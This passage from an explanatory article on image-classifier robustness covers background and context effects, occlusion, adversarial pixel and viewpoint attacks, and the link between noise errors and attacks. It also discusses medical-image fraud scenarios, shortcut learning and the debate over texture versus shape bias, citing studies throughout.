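odds of cow to seal = (odds from the animal's appearance) × (odds from the background)

If judging by the animal's appearance is right nine times in ten, the appearance gives odds of 9 to 1 for a cow. The beach gives odds of 1 to 99, because beaches are 99 times as common in the seal photographs as in the cow photographs. Multiplying these gives odds of 1 to 11, so the classifier should answer "seal" with about 92% confidence. That answer is wrong for this cow, although it is the best one for the collection as a whole. If the classifier could recognize the animal's shape well enough to give odds of 999 to 1 for a cow, it would answer "cow" at about 10 to 1 despite the beach.

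A background reduces a classifier's accuracy most when the object provides weak evidence and rarely appears against that background. These rare combinations can matter a great deal. For example, a car's camera sees most pedestrians on pavements and crossings and few on motorways, where they are in more danger.

Xiao and colleagues measured the worst case by trying many backgrounds behind each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. Some backgrounds caused this error for many objects, and the most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. In the random swap, however, few backgrounds changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

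#### How background affects newer models

*Noise or Signal* found that more accurate networks were better at using backgrounds and less easily misled by them. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP, and found that backgrounds still mislead models. The researchers removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted in objects from 918 classes, producing 953,862 test images from 260 backgrounds.

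They ranked each pasted object by how much its class differed from that of the object the background originally contained. They measured this difference with the last layer of ten trained classifiers, where each class has its own list of weights. Classes with similar lists, such as hens and other birds, count as close. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower, depending on the model, for the 25 most distant classes than for the 25 closest. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after they adjusted for object size, position and the difficulty of individual cut-outs and backgrounds.

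CLIP showed the same decline, so learning from captions had not removed it. Natural scenes tended to interfere with distant objects, but for some backgrounds, more often rooms, roads and other human settings, accuracy rose with distance. The result also depends on the measure, since the decline took a different form when Bersch and colleagues ranked classes by a dictionary's hierarchy or by the similarity of their names in CLIP. Nobody has checked whether their own measure matches people's idea of an unlikely setting. All 35 models are freely downloadable, so the test doesn't show how well the latest commercial chat models would do.

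One vision transformer made some of its errors even though many individual patches pointed to the right object. In these cases the model failed to combine the evidence correctly, though the right label was among its top five predictions 98.7% of the time. But in most of the additional errors on distant backgrounds, no patch showed much sign of the object.

### An elephant in the living room

The rest of a scene can change a model's answer too. Object detectors draw a box around each object they find and label it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into a picture of a living room. Depending on where they put it, a leading detector missed the elephant or called it a chair. The detector also stopped finding a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

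To measure how common this was, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. They matched the boxes the detector drew before and after, allowing a match only if the labels agreed, and computed

match score = (sum of the overlaps of matched boxes) / (number of detections before or after, whichever is larger)

The score excludes the pasted object, so a score of 1 means that nothing else changed, and losing one of two objects gives 0.5. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions, but at many of these the pasted object covered something. Where it covered none of the original detections, the score fell below 0.5 at 4.5% of positions and below 0.99 at 22.4%, though the larger figure includes boxes that only shifted a little. Large changes at a distance were therefore uncommon, but finding them did not require a search for an especially harmful image.

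Some of these errors have causes other than an object being out of place in a living room. A pasted object has unnaturally sharp edges. Detectors also delete boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box, so losing one detection can bring back another that had been suppressed, with further effects across the image. In a separate example, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. The label changed to "cat" when Rosenfeld and colleagues blacked out everything except the cat, and to "dog" when they then put random noise outside its box. The detector evidently used pixels from outside the box to label it.

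These were detectors from 2018, and 29 images is a small sample. Written words in an image can also mislead vision-language models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong word physically attached, such as on a sticker. Versions of CLIP with extra training to resist pixel changes were right on only 31.6% of them. SigLIP 2, a newer model, did better on nearly all of the paper's tests. A wrong label is a narrower problem than an unexpected object such as the elephant, so these results don't show how well current detectors handle the original test.

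### Why vision transformers can cope with missing patches

Covering part of an object with a blank patch removes evidence without adding misleading evidence. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, divided ImageNet pictures into a grid of 14 by 14 squares and blacked out squares at random. With half of the squares gone, DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, still had 70% accuracy. ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size, had 0.1%, the same as guessing among a thousand labels. With 90% of the squares gone, a larger transformer still classified 37% of the images correctly.

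The explanation lies in the weights that a transformer uses when its patches exchange information:

new content of patch *i* = *a*ᵢ₁*v*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ⱼ is the information from patch *j*. The weights *a*ᵢⱼ come from a softmax over relevance scores, so they depend on the picture and add up to 1. Suppose 98 visible patches each have a relevance score of 3 and 98 black ones each have −3. Each visible patch then gets exp(6), or about 400, times the weight of a black one. All the black patches together get about a quarter of 1% of the total weight, and the weight they would otherwise have had goes to the visible patches.

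A convolutional network applies the same filters to every picture, so it has no comparable way to reduce the influence of a black square, and the square's hard borders probably set off filters that respond to edges. Naseer and colleagues found evidence for the part of this explanation that concerns transformers. The later layers of a transformer gave most weight to the visible areas, and its final internal description of a half-blanked image correlated at 0.77 with that of the full image, compared with 0.13 for ResNet-50.

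The comparison favours transformers in one respect, because the black squares matched the patches into which the transformers cut the image, leaving every patch either intact or entirely blank. Training may also have helped, since many vision transformers learn from images in which a rectangle from one photograph covers part of another, which gives them practice with partly covered images.

### Why a real object in front is harder

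Removing random squares from an image rarely hides a whole part of an object. If a car's wheel fills nine squares and each square has a 50% chance of being removed, the chance that the entire wheel disappears is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. A single object that covers half of the car, such as a sofa, completely hides any wheel behind it.

When one object hides part of another, a network can respond to both. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) point out that a cat in front of a car activates the parts of a network that respond to fur, whereas a blank mask activates much less. They tested this with 500 pictures of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes, each behind two to four pasted animals, pieces of furniture or other objects, which in most pictures hid 60–80% of the vehicle. The networks had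 trained only on unobstructed vehicles.

| | Nothing in front | Objects in front |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| AlexNet with added memory | 77.7% | 46.0% |
| Part-based model | 92.9% | 67.0% |

An earlier method added memory to a network to restore its response to partly hidden objects. It raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% when blank masks hid the objects, but it did not help when real objects were in front of them. A method that works with blank masks therefore may not work with real obstructions.

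The human score is too generous. People typed the name of whatever they saw, without knowing that there were only five possible answers, and Zhu and colleagues left out 5,359 responses that fitted none of the five classes or more than one. If all of these counted as errors, human accuracy would be

0.933 × 19,341 / (19,341 + 5,359) ≈ 73%

That would be too harsh, because the networks could only answer with one of five labels. The fair figure for people is between 73% and 93%, so they did better than every network, but by an uncertain margin.

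Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, criticised this test for its small size, its pasted obstructions and its old networks. They took 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object from videos with real obstructions, and compared models with 20 people. Newer convolutional networks did better than older ones, and vision transformers did better still, with accuracy only modestly below people's. Fences and foliage remained difficult, especially for convolutional networks. These obstructions break the object into many small visible pieces, which people are good at joining up. The comparison used transformers from about 2021, such as DeiT and Swin, so it doesn't cover the chat models that came later.

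### Networks that look for parts

The part-based model in the table above first looks for 113 kinds of vehicle part, such as pedals and jet engines. It then counts each part it finds as evidence for a type of vehicle, depending on where the part appears. A licence plate low in the picture is strong evidence for a bus. If one part is hidden, the model can still use the others. The weakness of this approach is that people had to mark all those parts in the training images.

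Compositional networks avoid that work. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) keeps the early layers of an ordinary convolutional network and replaces its final layers with a model of how each class's parts are arranged. In simplified form, the score for a class is

score = sum over positions of max(fit to the part expected there, fit to "something in front")

If a cat covers a car's door, the features at that position match a door very poorly, and an ordinary final layer would count them as evidence against a car. The compositional network can instead treat them as something in front of the car, which limits how much they lower the car's score. The positions it treats this way also form a map of the obstruction, which the network learns to produce from class labels alone. Standard networks classified partly hidden objects less reliably than the compositional network, even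 when trained on images with severe obstructions.

A second paper with the same main title, *A Robust and Interpretable Model for Object Recognition under Occlusion* (2020), found that this works best when combined with early-layer features that change little when something blocks the object. Training the network to separate an object from its surroundings also made detection of partly hidden objects more reliable. However, later general-purpose models also improved without such a design. In a comparison that included a compositional network, Kassaw and colleagues found that vision transformers were more accurate on obstructed images than models built on convolutional networks.

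### When context is legitimate evidence

A classifier that loses accuracy on a strange background is not necessarily a bad one. A classifier arguably ought to use context, because context is informative and people use it too. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and note that a background may be necessary when the object is blurred. People are also slower to recognise objects that are out of place.

People seem to depend on context less than networks do. *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016) compared people with AlexNet on 127 classes. People were about 6 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet when only the object was visible, and AlexNet was much more accurate when only the background was visible. The human figure comes from 256 images, so the 6-point lead amounts to about 15 images.

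To separate useful context from harmful reliance on it, a tester can first show each object on a plain background and note which ones the classifier recognises. The tester then shows the missed objects on fitting backgrounds, which should help, and counts each new right answer as a benefit of context. The recognised objects are shown again on conflicting backgrounds. Any answer that becomes wrong counts as a harm, because the classifier had enough evidence from the object alone.

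This test needs a control for the effects of cutting and pasting, such as pasting the object onto a background from another image of the same class. It should also use backgrounds from the places where people will use the classifier. A pasture is good evidence of a cow on most farms, but an ink mark beside a mole may reflect only one clinic's habits.

Relying on the background can help or hurt a network's accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on objects with random backgrounds and another on ordinary photographs. The first network's accuracy was 17.3 points higher on images with random backgrounds, but lower on ordinary photographs, where the background usually fits the object.

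## How are deliberate attacks related to failures that happen by themselves?

A classifier fails by accident when someone happens to take a picture it gets wrong, and under attack when someone searches for such a picture. How closely the two are related depends on what the attacker can change. An attacker who can only move the camera finds the same kinds of failure that happen by chance, but more of them. An attacker who can adjust every pixel separately finds errors that rarely occur by chance, and training networks to resist those errors has done little to prevent ordinary failures.

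### What an attacker searches for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has searched for or altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the network, *L* the penalty that training tries to lower, and *S*(*x*) the set of changed images the attacker may use. The attacker looks for

the image *x*′ in *S*(*x*) that makes *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) as large as possible

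and succeeds if the network gives *x*′ a wrong label. Every image in *S*(*x*) should still show a *y* to a person. The calculation is training in reverse. Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the penalty, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

In the best-known version, *S*(*x*) contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most a tiny amount. Such changes can matter because there are so many pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that a simple classifier's preference for "cat" over "dog" is a weighted sum of these values, each between 0 and 1, and that the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If the value has a positive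 weight, the attacker raises it, and otherwise lowers it, so that every change favours "cat":

change in score = 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Under softmax, this multiplies the odds of "cat" against "dog" by exp(5.9), or about 365. A classifier that was 99% confident in "dog" would now be 79% confident in "cat".

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, randomly raising or lowering each value typically moves the score by 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the attack does. This classifier would therefore still work with faint camera noise but fail under an equally faint attack.

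*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too small for people to notice could make image networks give wrong labels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed this to small effects adding up, as they would in a weighted sum. Over small changes, a real network behaves enough like a weighted sum for this explanation to work.

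### From altered pixels to camera positions

Cameras don't make 150,528 coordinated changes to an image by accident, so pixel attacks provide little direct evidence about everyday use. Researchers have therefore tried attacks that are allowed to make other kinds of changes, including some that also happen without an attacker.

An attacker who can only rotate and shift the whole picture controls three numbers, an angle and two distances, so they can try a grid of combinations. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, which found the worst-case accuracy of 31% for an ordinary ImageNet classifier, also found that trying combinations works more reliably than following the gradient of the model's loss, the usual method for pixel attacks.

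Attackers can also change the object itself, for example by adding a conspicuous sticker with a pattern designed to make the network choose a wrong label. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made a classifier label it a rifle from most angles. They found the pattern by raising the average penalty over many simulated views, because a pattern that works from only one angle fails when the camera moves.

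#### ViewFool

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, left the object unaltered and searched only for camera positions from which a model misidentifies it. Their method needs about 100 pictures of an object, taken from known positions, to train a neural radiance field, a small network that gives the colour and density at any point in space when seen from any direction. A program can then use the network to render the object from new positions.

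Dong and colleagues limited the camera's three angles and three position values to ranges meant to keep the object recognisable to people. Within those limits, the method looks for a whole cloud of bad viewpoints, described by an average position and a spread. It adjusts the cloud to maximise

average penalty over the cloud + λ × entropy of the cloud

Entropy measures how spread out the cloud is, and λ sets how much weight it gets. Without the entropy term, the cloud would shrink towards the single worst viewpoint. A single viewpoint would be of little use with a real camera, because nobody can position one perfectly. It may also fool the model only because of a flaw in the rendering, which is less likely for a wide range of views.

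The search renders 50 viewpoints drawn from the cloud, checks which ones give a high penalty, moves the cloud towards them, and repeats this 100 times. It needs access only to the network's outputs, not its weights.

On 100 3D models, ResNet-50 misclassified 19% of the ordinary views used to build the radiance fields, 54% of randomly chosen views, and 89% of views drawn from the regions the search found. Within the limits tested, rotating the camera mattered more than moving it. The error rate was 84% when the search could only rotate the camera and 55% when it could only move it.

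These bad viewpoints formed clouds with a standard deviation of about 22° in yaw and between 3° and 8° in the other two angles. Nearly nine in ten of the views in them produced errors. The clouds are wide enough that a person holding a phone could take a photo from inside one by accident.

Dong and colleagues also tested this with eight real objects. They photographed each one with a phone, then filmed it from near the worst viewpoint the search had found. For seven of the objects, ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the video frames, including those of a toy-like school bus that it labeled a harmonica. It classified every frame of the eighth object, an orange, correctly.

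#### GMVFool and the gap between chance and search

An object can have several separate regions of bad viewpoints, and a single cloud of viewpoints covers only one of them well. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced GMVFool, which learns a mixture of clouds for each object. A longer version of the paper reports that GMVFool, using a faster kind of radiance field, cut the search from eight hours per object to about three minutes.

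The comparison was between GMVFool, set to use one cloud, and random viewpoints. The percentages are shares of the sampled views, so they don't show how many objects had at least one bad view.

| Network | Type | Errors on random views | Errors on views found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | convolutional | 79% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 64% | 92% |
| DeiT-B | vision transformer | 32% | 81% |
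| Swin-B | vision transformer | 20% | 74% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-B lowers the error rate by 44 percentage points on random views but by only 18 on views found by search. A test with random views would make Swin-B look about three times as reliable, although it still usually fails across large regions of viewpoints. Whether those regions matter in practice depends on how often cameras end up in them.

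Bad viewpoints also carry over between networks. Dong and colleagues found views that fooled ResNet-50 and showed them to nine other networks. Error rates ranged from 60% for Swin-B to 90% for MLP-Mixer, which is neither convolutional nor a transformer. Some of these errors would have happened on ordinary views too, but most of the 40 classifiers the team tested scored 70–80% on ordinary views, and none reached 50% on ImageNet-V, a set of 10,000 images made from the ResNet-50 viewpoints. All the images have white backgrounds, so an unusual setting can't explain the drop.

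Ruan and colleagues used GMVFool to build ImageNet-V+, a set of nearly 100,000 images of 1,000 synthetic objects. The best of 40 standard models, a large vision transformer, scored 29.37%. According to the longer paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the team chose the viewpoints because they caused one transformer, ViT-B/16, to make errors. That model scored 11.8%, while Swin-B scored 24%. Because the team picked difficult views, these scores do not estimate accuracy in ordinary use.

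The longer paper also tested vision-language models, which did better. The table below compares their accuracy on ImageNet-V+ with their accuracy on a general range of views of the same collection of objects.

| Model | General range of views | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network | 53.4% | 2.5% |
| CLIP with a large vision transformer | 76.2% | 48.5% |
| BLIP-2, largest version tested | 83.8% | 57.9% |

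The two versions of CLIP learned from captions in the same way, so training on captions doesn't by itself protect a model against bad viewpoints. The transformer version is also much larger, so we can't tell from the table how much of its advantage comes from its design and how much from its size. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Why errors in random noise imply nearby attacks

Adding noise to an image is a simple way to imitate an accident, since nobody chooses the individual changes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that a network which sometimes fails on noisy images must also fail on images that an attacker can make with far smaller changes.

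Suppose that someone adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each of an image's *n* values. Treat the image as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, and suppose that a flat boundary at distance *d* separates the images the network gets right from those it gets wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whatever the value of *n*. The network makes an error when this number exceeds *d*, so

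error rate = Φ(−*d*/σ), and therefore *d* = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate)

where Φ(*t*) is the chance that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation.

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The noise itself is much larger because it affects every dimension. Its typical length is σ√*n*, which is 5.54 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures with 3,072 values each. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a change 24 times smaller than the noise. For an image with 150,528 values, the typical length is about 39, and the attacker's change is about 167 times smaller.

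The formula also shows why reducing ordinary errors gives little protection against attacks. If the error rate in the same noise fell from one in a hundred to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error would grow only from 0.23 to 0.48. A user would probably never see the network fail in that noise, but an attacker would need a change only about twice as large as before.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They found the noise level at which each network had a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance was close to the prediction. In one ImageNet example, a network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one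 at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the search found an error at only 0.024, so the distance to one wrong label can greatly overstate how safe an image is from attack.

A theorem supports a narrower claim without assuming a flat boundary. If a network has a given error rate on noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(error rate) of an error. Any other boundary shape brings the errors closer than a flat one would. But the theorem covers distances from the noisy copies, while the usual pixel attack starts from a clean photograph, and for clean photographs the evidence for the link comes from the experiments.

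The argument suggests a practical way to check defences, because measuring a model's errors on noisy images is easier than finding the strongest attack. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to work until better attacks broke them. None had improved accuracy on noisy images, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts earlier.

#### Are the errors of the same kind?

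An adversarial error can be less excusable than an ordinary error close to it. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. When they trained a network on practically unlimited data, its ordinary errors lay mostly near this boundary, on images that people also found difficult, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, including on easy images.

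In one study, restricting the attacker to images that the task itself could have produced eliminated 90% of the adversarial errors. The remaining errors resembled ordinary errors on hard images. In that setting, most of the difference between attacks and accidental failures came from letting the attacker use images that would never occur naturally.

Adversarial viewpoints don't fit neatly into this division. A camera could really capture these views, yet networks misidentify many easily recognisable objects in them. A likely reason is that real training collections contain few such views. Kindermans and Staats could supply as many examples as they wanted, so their result gives no reason to expect viewpoint errors to be rare.

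### Why protection against pixel attacks carries over so poorly

Deliberate attacks and accidental failures do not seem to have a single cause, because training a network to resist attacks reduces some accidental failures and increases others. The standard defense against pixel attacks is adversarial training, in which the training software attacks the network's images at every step and trains the network to label the altered images correctly. This also helps with noise and blur. But in the CIFAR-10 tests by Ford and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly labeled only 55% of images with severely altered contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

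In a much larger comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on images with changes that were not made by computer. More accurate models tend to do better on every test set, so the researchers measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy predicted from its ordinary ImageNet score. If a model is predicted to get 65% on the shifted images and it gets 67%, its effective robustness is two points.

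On Recht and colleagues' second ImageNet test set, models' effective robustness was almost unrelated to how well they withstood pixel attacks (correlation −0.05) and only weakly related to how well they withstood noise, blur and similar damage (0.24). These correlations come from existing models, most of which gained little on the new test set, so an untried method could still improve both effective robustness and resistance to attacks.

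Taori and colleagues found two partial exceptions. The first was a test that used neighbouring video frames that look alike to people and scored each model on its worst frame. Adversarially trained models beat their predicted accuracy by 6.7 and 4.9 points on two such collections. However, adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that, on average, they still did worse on these frames than comparable models without it. The second exception was a set of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects. One adversarially trained model beat its predicted accuracy there by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than without that training.

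Results for viewpoint are less encouraging. Dong and colleagues tested 40 classifiers on ImageNet-V, including three versions of ResNet-50 with different strengths of adversarial training, and report that this training did not bring good results. The same was true on the larger ImageNet-V+. Training on adversarial viewpoints helped far more.

One would expect this from the permitted sets. Images that differ from a photograph by a few brightness steps never include the underside of the bus. Training on them can teach a network to ignore faint patterns, but not what the other sides of a bus look like. Tiny effects adding up also do not explain viewpoint errors, because moving the camera changes many pixels by a large amount.

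*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) argues that training against pixel attacks can make a network rely more on features that correlate with the label in training but aren't part of the object, such as the background. This might happen because attackers can easily erase some features of the object itself, such as the fine texture of a cow's coat. The network then gains by relying on the green of the pasture, which small pixel changes can't remove. A later theoretical analysis, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), finds that whether training has this effect depends on how easily the network can separate the classes by each feature and how strongly the misleading feature correlates with the label.

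### Who would attack a medical classifier?

The most obvious motive for a deliberate attack is money. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, described how people in health care could profit from a program's wrong answer. For example, if an insurer pays for an operation only when a program confirms the diagnosis from a picture, a clinic that earns money from the operation benefits when the program reports disease. In the paper's illustrations, a network's diagnosis of a harmless mole changes to "malignant" after a small change to the pixels, and also after the picture is rotated.

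One objection is that a fraudster has easier options. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes invisible. By that reasoning, a dishonest clinic could send in a picture of another patient's melanoma. But an invisibly altered picture still shows the right patient's mole, which helps the clinic if an auditor compares the picture with the mole.

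A robust classifier also wouldn't stop an attacker whose altered images can deceive doctors. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added signs of lung cancer to some CT scans and removed them from others. The altered scans misled both radiologists and a screening program.

These were all demonstrations by researchers, so they show what is possible, not how often it happens. Real fraud of this kind would be hard to detect because it would leave an ordinary-looking picture attached to an ordinary claim, so a lack of known cases would be weak evidence that nobody had tried it.

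Choosing between photographs takes even less skill than altering one. The networks that Young and colleagues tested sometimes gave different labels to similar photographs of the same skin lesion. Someone who wants a particular label for such a lesion could keep taking photographs until the network gives it. A nurse who retakes a blurred photograph could get the same wrong label by accident. A digital fingerprint stored when the camera takes the picture would expose later changes to the file, but it would not reveal that someone had discarded earlier photographs.

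## Why do accurate networks fail in these ways?

A network can classify its training photographs correctly in many different ways, some of which stop working when the camera moves or the background changes. According to the best-supported explanations, networks fail on new viewpoints because training photographs show most objects from only a few angles, and they fail on new backgrounds because they learn whatever clues predict the label, whether or not those clues belong to the object. Neither explanation accounts for every failure, and researchers also point to network design, chance during training, and patterns that people can't see.

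### Missing angles in the training photographs

People photograph most objects from a few common angles. Training corrects a network's errors only on the pictures in its training set, so errors on views missing from that set, such as the underside of a bus, go uncorrected. If this explains the failures, adding pictures from the missing angles should help, and it might also help with objects that the new pictures don't show.

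Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, using image collections with controlled viewing angles. One collection had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, taken from six directions, giving 36 combinations. They held back six combinations from training, with each vehicle and each direction appearing in exactly one of them. A network's training images might include no tanks from the side, for example, but would include tanks from other directions and other vehicles from the side.

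They then trained networks to name both the vehicle and the direction, using more and more of the remaining combinations but always 70,000 pictures in total. With more combinations, the networks' average score across the two tasks rose on the held-back combinations and fell somewhat on new pictures of familiar ones. Accuracy at naming the vehicle alone did not rise every time.

The variety of combinations itself helped. A larger set of combinations is also more likely to include an angle close to the missing one, so Madan and colleagues ran a version that started with the closest angles and added more and more distant ones. Performance on the held-back combinations still improved.

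They also looked for a change inside the networks. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, they found the vehicle it responded to most and calculated

selectivity = (*r* − *q*) / (*r* + *q*)

invariance = 1 − (highest response to that vehicle − lowest response to it, over all directions)

where *r* is the unit's average response to that vehicle and *q* is its average response to the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. A unit with *r* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2 has a selectivity of 0.6. If its response to tanks varies between 0.7 and 0.9 as the tank turns, its invariance is 0.8. The combined score is the square root of the product, here 0.69. Training on more combinations raised the typical score, as one would expect if the networks were learning to recognise a tank from any side. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that these units caused the improvement.

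Missing angles can't be the whole explanation, because the same pictures gave different results in different networks. Two separate networks, one for the vehicle and one for the direction, did far better on held-back combinations than one network that shared its layers between the tasks. On rendered pictures of cars, this held even when the separate networks had an eighth as many units. In another example, Abbas and Deny's best network for rotated objects had 480 million weights, but a version with 66 million, trained by the same method on the same 300 million pictures, did no better than many networks trained on far fewer pictures.

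The turntable experiment was also easier than everyday recognition in one way, since the training images showed at least one vehicle from every direction, whereas web photographs show hardly anything from below. Madan and colleagues did test networks on an unseen direction, by training them only on views between the front and the side of cars and then testing them on the backs. Variety helped there too, but the networks had to distinguish only five car models.

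#### Views that no training set can fix

Some errors at odd angles happen because the picture doesn't contain enough information. A painting seen edge-on is a thin line, whatever it shows. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) separated such views from merely unusual ones. They looked for angles at which a small camera movement greatly changed a model's internal description of the picture, then grouped those views by similarity.

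For pictures of household products, CLIP's top five labels included the right one for 69% of stable views, 43% of unusual views and 3% of views that hid the object's structure. Error rates over all angles therefore include some errors that more training photographs could not prevent. The researchers judged which group of views was "unusual" by looking at samples from it, and did not count how often those angles appeared in CLIP's training data. The drop from 69% to 43% therefore fits the explanation that CLIP fails on angles missing from its training data, but doesn't confirm it.

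### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, such as the pasture behind a cow or a hospital's metal marker on a chest X-ray. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many apparently unrelated failures come from shortcuts.

They illustrated this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, as would one based on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. There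 was no way to tell from these pictures which rule the developers wanted.

If networks rely on shortcuts, collecting more pictures from the same source should help little, because the shortcut works just as well in the new pictures. This matches the background experiments by Xiao and colleagues and by Beery and colleagues, where such pictures barely helped.

The weakness of the explanation is that it doesn't predict which clue a network will learn, so people can attribute almost any failure to a shortcut after they find it. The best-known attempt to predict the clue concerns texture.

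#### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by their surface texture. To test this, they used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another, for example giving a cat the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 kinds of object and had people and networks classify each one.

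People's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17% and 43% for three other convolutional networks.

Texture is often enough to classify ImageNet photographs. A network that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. Training therefore does little to make a network learn an object's overall shape.

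Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the preference for texture came from the training photographs or the architecture. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture had come largely from the training photographs.

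The new network also coped better with most kinds of image damage, although not with blur. It is less clear whether its preference for shape was the reason. An object detector based on the network scored 70.6, compared with 70.7 for one based on an ordinary network. The score rose to 74.0 only when the network had trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures, so some of the benefit may come from the extra variety.

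#### Was it ever texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this result in their paper *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the repainting program covers both the object and the background with the texture, which gives the texture more area than the shape. The program also transfers colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. People in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

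Burgert and colleagues weakened one clue at a time, instead of setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into tiles and shuffled the tiles to disrupt shape, smoothed fine detail to reduce texture, or removed colour. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
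|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Cutting images into 36 tiles and shuffling them reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing the images did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape (the outlines of an object's parts) and that better training reduces this reliance.

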